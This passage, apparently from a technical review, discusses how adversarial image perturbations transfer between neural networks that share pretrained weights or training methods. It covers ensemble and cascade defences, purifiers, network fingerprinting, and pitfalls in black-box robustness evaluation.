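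Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the parent. It changes the image until the parent's representation of it points in a very different direction from that of the clean image. This generally worked better than attacks from fine-tuned sources that matched the target in only some respects. They conclude that having the parent's weights is about as useful to an attacker as having all the other information about the target. If the parent is public, a developer who keeps the dataset and fine-tuning recipe secret would therefore gain little protection.

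These experiments don't show how much of the success comes from the exact weights. Ban and Dong computed the perturbations in their main results on the target's own parent, and Arakelyan and colleagues' fine-tuned source models all shared the target's parent. The missing control is a second model with the same architecture and pretraining data but different random starting weights. If perturbations computed on that model worked equally well, an attacker would not need the parent. The deepfake detectors offer indirect evidence that the weights matter, but that experiment also lacked this control.

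All these attackers also know which public model is the parent. A developer may not disclose the parent, and an attacker who guesses wrong has a source model that matches the target less closely.

### Newer attacks through public models

More recent attacks disrupt a wider range of tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) computed perturbations on CLIP (a model trained on images and their captions) and on vision transformers. The perturbations disrupted classification, captioning, image retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation.

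*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also choose which wrong answer a model gives without knowing its task. The attacker picks an image of the desired class and trains a network, called a generator, to perturb each input so that the public model represents it much like the chosen image. Any classifier that relies on this representation should then give the perturbed input the same answer as the chosen image.

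Lei and colleagues tested ten public ResNet18 models pretrained on CIFAR10. The table gives the average share of perturbed images that the target model assigned to the chosen image's class.

| Attacker's images | Target's task: CIFAR10 | Target's task: STL10 | Target's task: Animals10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

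The lowest average covers rates from 21% for one pretraining method to 98% for another. These rates include images that already belonged to the chosen class, which made up about 6% of Animals10 and 10% of the other two datasets.

In Lei and colleagues' formulation, the target is the public model with its weights unchanged and a new output layer on top. The attacker therefore knows nearly the whole target, which makes it much easier to attack than a fully fine-tuned network. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also considers attackers who have the public model, and studies defenders who control only the fine-tuning.

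Vulnerabilities of a pretrained language model can survive fine-tuning too, as Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away*.

### One source or many

An attacker without the parent can try several sources. Mamede and colleagues measured how much this could help against their 60 deepfake detectors. For each manipulated image, they took the perturbation from any eligible source that did the most damage to the target. The table gives the average success rate over all targets.

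| Sources | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, averaged over all 59 | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Best of all 59 for each image | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Best for each image, strict exclusions | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The strict exclusions remove every source that has the same backbone as the target or was trained on all the target's manipulated training images. This leaves 30 sources for most targets and 40 for those trained on every type of manipulation. With two attacks, the attacker has 60 or 80 perturbations to choose from for each image.

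None of the remaining sources shares the target's backbone, so none can have its starting weights, and the 64.5% success rate doesn't depend on sharing them. But half of the sources share the target's pretraining data, so the attacker still knows something about how the developer trained the target. The rate rises by 32 points when all 59 sources are eligible, but this gain combines the effects of shared weights, architecture and training data with the effect of having more sources to choose from.

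These rates are upper bounds on what an attacker could achieve with the same set of perturbations. Choosing the best one for each image requires the target's response to all of them. Suppose that an attacker has 60 perturbations for an image and each has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

An attacker who can submit only one image still has a 2% chance of success, while one who can retry until the detector accepts an image can reach 70%. How close a real attacker comes to the bound therefore depends on how many attempts the system allows and what it reveals after each one.

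The bound applies only to these sources and attacks, and the targets could be more vulnerable to a larger collection of sources or a better attack.

Low transfer from one source is weak evidence of robustness for the same reason. AutoAttack perturbations had an average success rate of only 7%, but the best perturbations from other detectors fooled each target on at least 63% of images. Both attacks almost always worked in white-box tests, so the low average reflects poorly matched sources, and an attacker with a better source would succeed much more often.

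The detectors were not very accurate. On a test set with all types of manipulation, a detector ranked a random manipulated image above a random real one 75% of the time on average, and only 63% when the real images came from another dataset. The success rates count only manipulated images that the target had detected, but stronger detectors might still be harder to fool.

### Adversarially trained sources

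An attacker who doesn't know how the developer trained the target must choose between standard and adversarially trained source models. Two experiments seem to conflict on which is better. Na and colleagues used 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR10. *Defense That Attacks* used four small source designs and eight larger target designs on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Both used iterative attacks at ε = 16. The table gives the target's accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

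| Source → target | ResNets on CIFAR10 | Mixed designs on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 2.7%, 4.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained → standard | 60.1%, 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 55.8%, 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 28.5%, 25.3% | 13.2% |

Across the experiments, adversarially trained targets were much more vulnerable to sources with similar training. Against standard targets, an adversarially trained source was far worse than a standard one on CIFAR10 but slightly better on ImageNet.

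The standard sources may explain why the CIFAR10 and ImageNet results differ. On CIFAR10, the standard source had the same architecture as the target, and its perturbations already fooled the target on about 97% of images, so any other source was likely to do worse. On ImageNet, the source and target had different architectures, which left more room for improvement. The training methods also differed, as Na and colleagues used one-step adversarial training, while the ImageNet networks used a method that reuses each batch and updates the perturbation each time.

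Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the source's robustness more finely. They used ResNet-50 networks trained against perturbations of Euclidean length 0 (standard training), 0.1 or 1, among others. They attacked a range of standard ImageNet networks at ε = 16, choosing a wrong class for each image in advance. The table gives the share of images that the target assigned to that class.

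| Target | Standard source | Robust to length 0.1 | Robust to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust source beat the standard one on all ten targets tested. The more robust source did worse than the standard one on only two, DenseNet-121 and NASNetLarge, the targets on which the standard source worked best. This fits the explanation above that robustness in the source helps most when a standard source is a poor match for the target, and can hurt when it is a good match.

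Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not respond to many of the fragile patterns that standard networks use, so an attack on it leaves those patterns alone. A slightly robust source still responds to many of them. Against adversarially trained targets, attack success kept increasing with the source's robustness. These attacks were targeted, so general damage to the image is unlikely to explain their success, though it could explain some of the errors in the untargeted ImageNet comparison.

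For an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained, a slightly robust source network is therefore a better choice than a standard or highly robust one. No one has tested whether it also beats a standard network that shares the target's starting weights.

### Combining several sources

An ensemble attack computes one perturbation on several source models at once, for example by averaging their gradients. It needs no feedback from the target model, unlike picking the best perturbation for each image. Suya and colleagues describe it as the simplest way to improve a transfer attack.

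A small calculation shows what an ensemble can add. Suppose that m sources and the target all have gradients of the same length, and that any two of these gradients have cosine similarity c. The similarity between the sources' average gradient and the target's is then

c · √m / √(1 + (m − 1)c)

Averaging reduces what is particular to one source and keeps what the sources share. The table applies the formula to the illustrative similarities from the simple model of an inherited gradient, which were 0.30 for networks with different starting weights and 0.55 for networks with the same starting weights.

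| Number of sources | All starts different | All starts the same as the target's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.74 |

In this model, a very large ensemble of networks with different starting weights is about as good as one network that shares the target's starting weights. An ensemble of four gives more than half of the improvement that the very large ensemble gives over a single network with different starting weights. An attacker without the parent network can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage by training more networks, and an attacker who has the parent can still gain by fine-tuning it several times.

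The calculation covers only a one-step attack and assumes every source is equally similar to the target. Real ensembles can fail when the target differs from all their members in the same way. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, attacks on eight closely related vision-language models did not transfer to the model with two-stage training. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust sources to strengthen their attack but did not test this.

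### Pitfalls of black-box evaluation

Many experiments give the attacker unusually good data. Suya and colleagues found that most transfer attacks use source models trained on data that closely match the target's. They found no attacks designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Na and colleagues' transfer results may also overstate what an outsider could achieve, because their attacker has unusually good data too.

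One attack can also look better than another because the attacker knows more. Arakelyan and colleagues report that their parent-only attack beat a strong query-based attack, but the query-based attack did not have the parent's weights, so the comparison shows that those weights are valuable but doesn't establish that the method is better. Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier paper and overturned its claim by giving the weaker attack access to source networks as well.

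An attack that uses more information from the target isn't always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted an existing attack to use the target's score for its top class, with up to 100,000 queries per image. It clearly outperformed the previous best attack for that setting, but usually did worse than an attack that used only the predicted class. A target that resists the best-known attack in a little-studied setting may therefore be vulnerable to one that needs less information.

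Some experimenters choose attack settings after seeing the results on the target. Ban and Dong saved each perturbation at four stages of the computation and reported the best result. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* uses the highest success rate over several sources as one of its measures. An attacker could match these figures only with feedback from the target or a lucky guess.

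Finally, Suya and colleagues criticize giving every transfer attack the same number of steps, because a step can take much longer in one attack than in another and a real attacker has limited time. When the researchers gave every attack the same amount of time, some attacks completed more steps and reached higher success rates.

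## What shared starting weights mean for defences

Na and colleagues compared starting weights because they wanted to build a defence. If networks that share starting weights have similar iterative perturbations, a new network could train on perturbations computed on an older one and learn to resist those computed on itself. Other researchers have tried the opposite, making networks differ so that one perturbation can't fool them all.

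### Cascade adversarial training

One-step adversarial training leaves a network weak against iterative attacks, and computing iterative perturbations afresh for every batch is slow. Cascade adversarial training borrows them from a network that has already finished training. For 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR10, Na and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network from a 10-epoch checkpoint, using one-step adversarial training with pivot loss.
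2. They computed basic iterative perturbations on this network for the training images, at every whole-number budget from 1 to 16.
3. They returned to the same checkpoint and trained a new network on clean images, the perturbed images from step 2 and one-step perturbations computed on the new network itself.

The first network no longer changes, so its perturbations can be computed once and reused. With the usual rule for the number of steps, covering the 16 budgets takes about 170 gradient computations per image. A full training run passes over each image about 240 times, so seven-step PGD training of the same length would take almost 1,700 gradient computations per image.

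Training a new network on perturbations computed on another network is useful only if they resemble those an attacker would compute on the new one. Na and colleagues found that this resemblance weakened with depth when networks started from different weights, so they started both networks from the same checkpoint. However, they didn't train any cascade network from a different checkpoint than its source network, so their results can't show whether sharing starting weights helped.

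The table gives white-box results for the 110-layer networks. Ensemble adversarial training, the main alternative, uses one-step perturbations from pretrained standard networks. The last column gives the number of test images, out of 100, for which the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example within the budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step, ε = 16 | Basic iterative, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 |
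|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4 |
| One-step with pivot loss | 92.3% | 91.6% | 20.9% | 7 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 91.3% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Cascade with pivot loss | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15 |

Cascade training raised accuracy under the basic iterative attack from 9.2% to 33.4%, and adding pivot loss raised it to 42.5%. But cascade training alone barely changed the Carlini–Wagner result, which suggests the network mainly learned to resist the kind of attack used in its training. With pivot loss, cascade and ensemble training did about equally well against Carlini–Wagner.

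Accuracy under the one-step attack fell, but the drop overstates the loss of robustness. The network with ordinary one-step training classified perturbed images more accurately than clean ones (95.2% against 92.3%), so its high score reflected weak perturbations more than robustness.

### Black-box tests of the cascade

Na and colleagues also attacked each 110-layer network with iterative perturbations from seven source networks, including a standard network and networks trained with each defence. The table gives the target's accuracy at ε = 16 under the most damaging source. For the second column of results, they swapped the sources and targets.

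| Target's training | Worst case, first test | Worst case, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial | 27.9% | 41.0% |
| One-step with pivot loss | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Ensemble | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| Cascade | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 67.7% | 45.5% |
| Cascade with pivot loss | 63.9% | 40.9% |

In the first test, cascade training raised worst-case accuracy from 27.9% to 56.4%, and adding pivot loss raised it to 63.9%. Ensemble training with pivot loss reached 67.7%. After the swap, both cascade networks did slightly worse than the network with ordinary one-step training. Changing the set of networks can therefore make a difference at least as large as the benefit in the first test, so the two tests together don't establish that cascade training improves worst-case robustness.

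Every source in both tests had different starting weights from its target, so the tests do not cover an attacker who has the target's checkpoint. Na and colleagues could have tested this case without training more networks, because they had trained all seven kinds of network from each of the two checkpoints. Their 20-layer tests with shared starting weights included no cascade networks.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. A cascade network has trained on perturbations from a network that shares its starting weights, so it might be unusually resistant to perturbations from other networks with those starting weights. But those networks' gradients might also match its own more closely, which would help the attacker.

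### What replaced the method

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, the conference that accepted the cascade paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or misleading, so ordinary attacks fail even though adversarial images still exist. The three researchers completely broke six of these defences and partly broke the seventh.

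Cascade training was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what Na and colleagues had claimed, but the claim was modest. Athalye and colleagues put its accuracy at 16% for a budget of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 4 on the 0–255 scale), compared with over 70% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The 16% is close to Na and colleagues' own result for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which 15 images in 100 survived, while the 42.5% came from a weaker attack.

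The two methods' networks also differed in architecture, so the gap isn't due to the training method alone. Still, PGD training removes the need for the cascade, because it generates iterative perturbations at every step from the network being trained. There is no second network to share starting weights with. Wiedeman and Wang later described adversarial training as the only approach that had demonstrated true robustness, and all four robust ImageNet classifiers in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues used it.

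### Retraining from fresh weights

A defender whose weights have leaked, or who wants to avoid attacks through a public parent model, could train a replacement from new random weights. This would remove any weakness that comes from the shared start, but not the weaknesses that independently trained networks have in common.

Retraining a network from new starting weights can leave it vulnerable to most transferred perturbations. About 90% of PGD perturbations transferred between the differently seeded ResNet18 networks of Ravikumar and colleagues. The basic Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the source network misclassifies the image, and only 3.9% of its perturbations transferred. When Ravikumar and colleagues required the source to misclassify with high confidence, the rate rose to 82.9%, although the largest pixel change also rose from about 5 to 22 on the 0–255 scale. New starting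 weights therefore offer good protection only against an attacker who keeps perturbations as small as possible.

### Ensembles with dissimilar gradients

Since independent training leaves so much in common, several groups have trained the members of an ensemble together and penalized their similarity. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty for aligned input gradients:

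penalty = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of networks a and b

The exponential gives the most similar pair the most weight. Training minimizes the networks' average cross-entropy plus a multiple of this penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi also replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero, because the many zeros in ReLU gradients kept the penalty from training the networks effectively.

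The experiments tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR10. The attacker knew the architecture and training data, and used a separately trained ensemble of five as the source. The table gives the target ensemble's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale). The momentum attack is iterative and averages gradients over successive steps.

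| Target ensemble | Clean | Iterative attack | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Diversity training | 84.0% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Both methods | 84.7% | 79.7% | 74.1% |

Diversity training was a large improvement over ordinary training, but ensemble adversarial training helped more and reduced clean accuracy less. At three times the budget, the momentum attack cut the diversity-trained ensemble's accuracy to 11.7%. Combining the two methods gave the best protection against the momentum attack at the smaller budget.

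Dissimilar gradients at the clean image may not be enough. Suppose a perturbation of length η is perpendicular to a network's gradient there. If the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, the perturbation can still raise the loss by up to

β · η² / 2

TRS, a 2021 method, is therefore also designed to make β small. *LOTOS* (2024) reports that TRS outperformed earlier methods, and that more recent work adds adversarial training to such ensembles. This addition suggests that diversity alone has not been enough.

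### Ensembles with dissimilar features

Two other methods are meant to change what the networks learn. DVERGE, from 2020, identifies the fragile patterns each network uses and trains the ensemble's members to depend on different ones. Wiedeman and Wang point out that DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because the search involves repeatedly optimizing new images.

Wiedeman and Wang's method penalizes linear correlation between the late features of two networks. It fits the best linear formula from one network's features to the other's, calculates the share of variance R² that the formula explains, and adds a penalty of about −log(1 − R²). In their example, with each network's features compressed to one dimension, R² was 0.991 before decorrelation and 0.605 after, which gives penalties of about 4.7 and 0.9. Transfer on MNIST fell with little change in clean accuracy,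 which went from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones.

Wiedeman and Wang also ran a simplified version of DVERGE on pairs of networks. Attacks transferred less between pairs that had first trained with the decorrelation penalty than between pairs that had trained normally. The two methods therefore seem to add to each other, although the test was small.

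In a further experiment, Wiedeman and Wang built a network with two paths that each reconstruct the input image, and attacked both paths at once. On MNIST, the fewer layers the paths shared, the more often at least one reconstruction was classified correctly. Shared layers pass the same damage to both paths. But Wiedeman and Wang counted an image as correct if either reconstruction was classified correctly, and a deployed system would have no way to determine which one was right.

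They suggest another use, as a defence against black-box attacks. The defender trains an ordinary network as a stand-in for the attacker's source, then trains the deployed network to have features uncorrelated with the stand-in's. They did not test this, and an attacker who learned of the method could train a source in the same way.

### Attacking the whole ensemble

An attacker with access to the whole ensemble doesn't need a perturbation for one member to transfer to the others. They can compute one perturbation on several members at once. If m members have gradients of equal length, and any two of these have cosine similarity c, a step along the average gradient raises each member's loss by

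√( (1 + (m − 1) · c) / m )

times as much as an attack on that member alone. This assumes the linear approximation and a limit on the perturbation's overall length.

An attacker needs to fool three models in an ensemble of five that decides by majority vote. Five vectors can't all point in nearly opposite directions from one another, so the lowest similarity that all ten pairs can share is −0.25.

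| Similarity between members | Effect kept on each of three members | k needed to fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (illustrative independent networks) | 73% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 58% | 1.7 |
| −0.25 (lowest possible) | 41% | 2.4 |

As before, k is the white-box rise in loss divided by the rise needed for misclassification. Even perfect diversity only raises the required k from 1.4 to 2.4, which an attacker could offset by increasing the budget by about 75%. Standard networks often have k well above 2.4, so an ensemble can resist this attack only if each member is also hard to fool.

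Many published attacks on ensembles have been weaker than they could be because they average the networks' gradients, which lets a network with large gradients dominate. For example, if three networks have gradients of 10, −1 and −1 at one pixel, the average is positive and the attack raises the pixel, although lowering it would harm two of the three networks. Ravikumar and colleagues averaged only the signs of the gradients, which increased attack success by a factor of up to 1.56 with no extra computation.

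They used this stronger attack to test ensembles of networks between which attacks had transferred poorly. One ensemble combined a standard ResNet18 with two versions that reduce each colour value to one or two bits. At a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it was 8.43 times as robust as the standard network but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network alone. Most of the gain therefore came from reducing the colour values rather than from combining the networks.

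### Weaknesses that robust defences share

Training defences for robustness can itself make them more alike. Wang and colleagues found this effect in adversarially trained classifiers, and found it was much stronger in purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation from an image before it reaches a classifier. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image, while diffusion purifiers add noise and then use a generative model to remove it.

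Their attack runs PGD through a small diffusion purifier and the classifier together, averaging the gradient over five random passes at each step. They then tried the perturbations on eight other purifiers. The table gives error rates at ε = 4 for five of the eight.

| Purifier | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the source purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
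| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, which includes the same classifier with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. General damage to the images is unlikely to explain these results, because targeted attacks at ε = 16 also succeeded, 82.3% of the time on average.

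All the systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights, so the result applies to a defender who hides only the purifier. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing the classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, since perturbations computed through a mean filter fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. That shows the source purifier affects transfer, but not how often the attack would work if the defender also used a different classifier.

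A third experiment, by Wang and colleagues, is more directly relevant to starting weights. The systems they tested answered questions about images and used either CLIP or one of three robust encoders, made from CLIP by adversarial fine-tuning. Attacks computed on CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders on at most 0.6% of images. Attacks computed on one robust encoder fooled systems with another on 6.0% to 11.8% of images, which is 43% to 91% of the target's white-box error. For the robust classifiers of different designs, that share was only 10% to 32%.

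Sharing pretrained starting weights was therefore not enough for transfer when only one of the encoders was adversarially trained. It may have contributed to the high normalized transfer between robust encoders, but those encoders also shared an architecture, and every system used the same language model. The experiment did not include a robust encoder trained from different starting weights.

### Switching at random

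Some defences choose a module at random for each input, so an attacker can't know which one will process it. Wang and colleagues warn that this fails if one perturbation works on all the modules. They did not test this, but their results allow a simple calculation.

Choosing one of the eight purifiers at random, with equal probability, would make a system easier to fool than always using ContrastDiff, the purifier that resisted this attack best. A single submission would succeed 79.5% of the time against the random system, which is the average rate across the eight purifiers, and 58.0% of the time against ContrastDiff. An attacker who could resubmit the image to the random system would succeed even more often.

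Switching is useful when the modules have different weaknesses. If each perturbation fooled exactly one of eight modules, choosing a module at random would reduce its success rate to 12.5%, while an attacker who knew the module in advance could always succeed. The defender should therefore measure transfer between the modules before relying on the switch. Modules fine-tuned from the same parent would be risky. Wang and colleagues conclude that future defences should aim for different vulnerabilities as well as individual robustness.

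### Recognizing copied networks

Shared vulnerability can also help a defender identify a stolen network. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) considers a company that lets customers query its network. A customer can collect the answers, train a copy on them and offer the copy as their own. The company needs to distinguish such copies from networks trained independently for the same task.

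An adversarial example is conferrable if it produces the same wrong answer in copies but not in independent networks. Its score is

(share of copies fooled) × (1 − share of independent networks fooled)

To make these examples, the company trains 18 copies of its network and 18 independent networks. It then searches for perturbations that score well on these networks, and the examples that score at least 0.95 form the fingerprint. To check a suspect network, the company submits these examples to it and counts how often its answers match those of the company's own network. At a perturbation budget of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 6 on the 0–255 scale), the threshold for calling the suspect a copy is 75% agreement.

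The examples separated copies from independent networks less sharply when tested on networks not used in the search. At a budget of 0.01, they fooled 85% of new copies and 42% of new independent networks on average, for a score of 0.49. At 0.15, they fooled 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. A larger budget makes the perturbations transfer better to independent networks too, which helps an attacker but makes copies harder to identify.

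Even so, in a test on CIFAR10, every retrained copy scored higher than every independent network on a fingerprint of 100 examples, giving an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. An earlier fingerprint, IPGuard, had an area of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The copies in this test acquired some of the original's particular vulnerabilities by learning from its answers, without inheriting its weights. Shared starting weights are therefore only one way that two networks can become more alike than independent ones. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning and pruning, where the copy does start from the original's weights.

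Two methods removed the fingerprint. After adversarial training from scratch, only 15% of the examples still worked at a budget of 0.025. The second method started the copy from a network pretrained on ImageNet32, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR10 images with the original's answers. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this copy became accurate so quickly that it had too few updates to acquire the original's weaknesses. The same method did not remove the fingerprint with images from a different collection.

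Many real networks share a pretrained parent, but the independent networks in these tests did not share one with the company's network. If two developers fine-tune the same public model without copying each other, their networks might still share enough vulnerabilities for one to look like a copy of the other. Before accusing anyone of copying, the company should include networks from the same parent among its independent examples.

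### What a sound test should include

A robustness claim should state the budget, the accuracy and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues argue that the attacker should know at least the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the network. The attacker should also design the attack after the defence is complete, so that it can exploit the defence's particular weaknesses.

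Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a white-box attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack
- success stays below 100% with no limit on the perturbation
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses
- a larger budget doesn't increase success

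The second sign revealed a weakness in thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training appeared to have 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but perturbations from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attack designed around the encoding reduced it to 30%.

A test that uses several attacks or sources should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose that two sources each leave the target with 40% accuracy, but only 10% of images survive both. Reporting the worse source gives an accuracy of 40%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 10%. Na and colleagues' worst-case figures have this limitation, so their networks' accuracy could have been considerably lower against an attacker who chose the best source for each image.

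To find out what a shared start costs the defender, the test also needs sources at different distances from the target.

| Source | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint or parent, trained by the same method | Someone who has the starting weights and knows the defence |
| Different start, trained by the same method | Someone who has read a description of the defence |
| Different start and method, both standard and slightly robust | Someone who knows little about the target |
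| Several of these attacked together | Someone with time to train more networks |

The difference between the first two rows estimates the effect of the shared start if the architecture, data and amount of training are the same. The tester should repeat the comparison with several starts and swap the sources and targets, because a swap alone erased the cascade's advantage. An ensemble or switching defence also needs a test in which the attacker computes a single perturbation on all the defence's modules at once.
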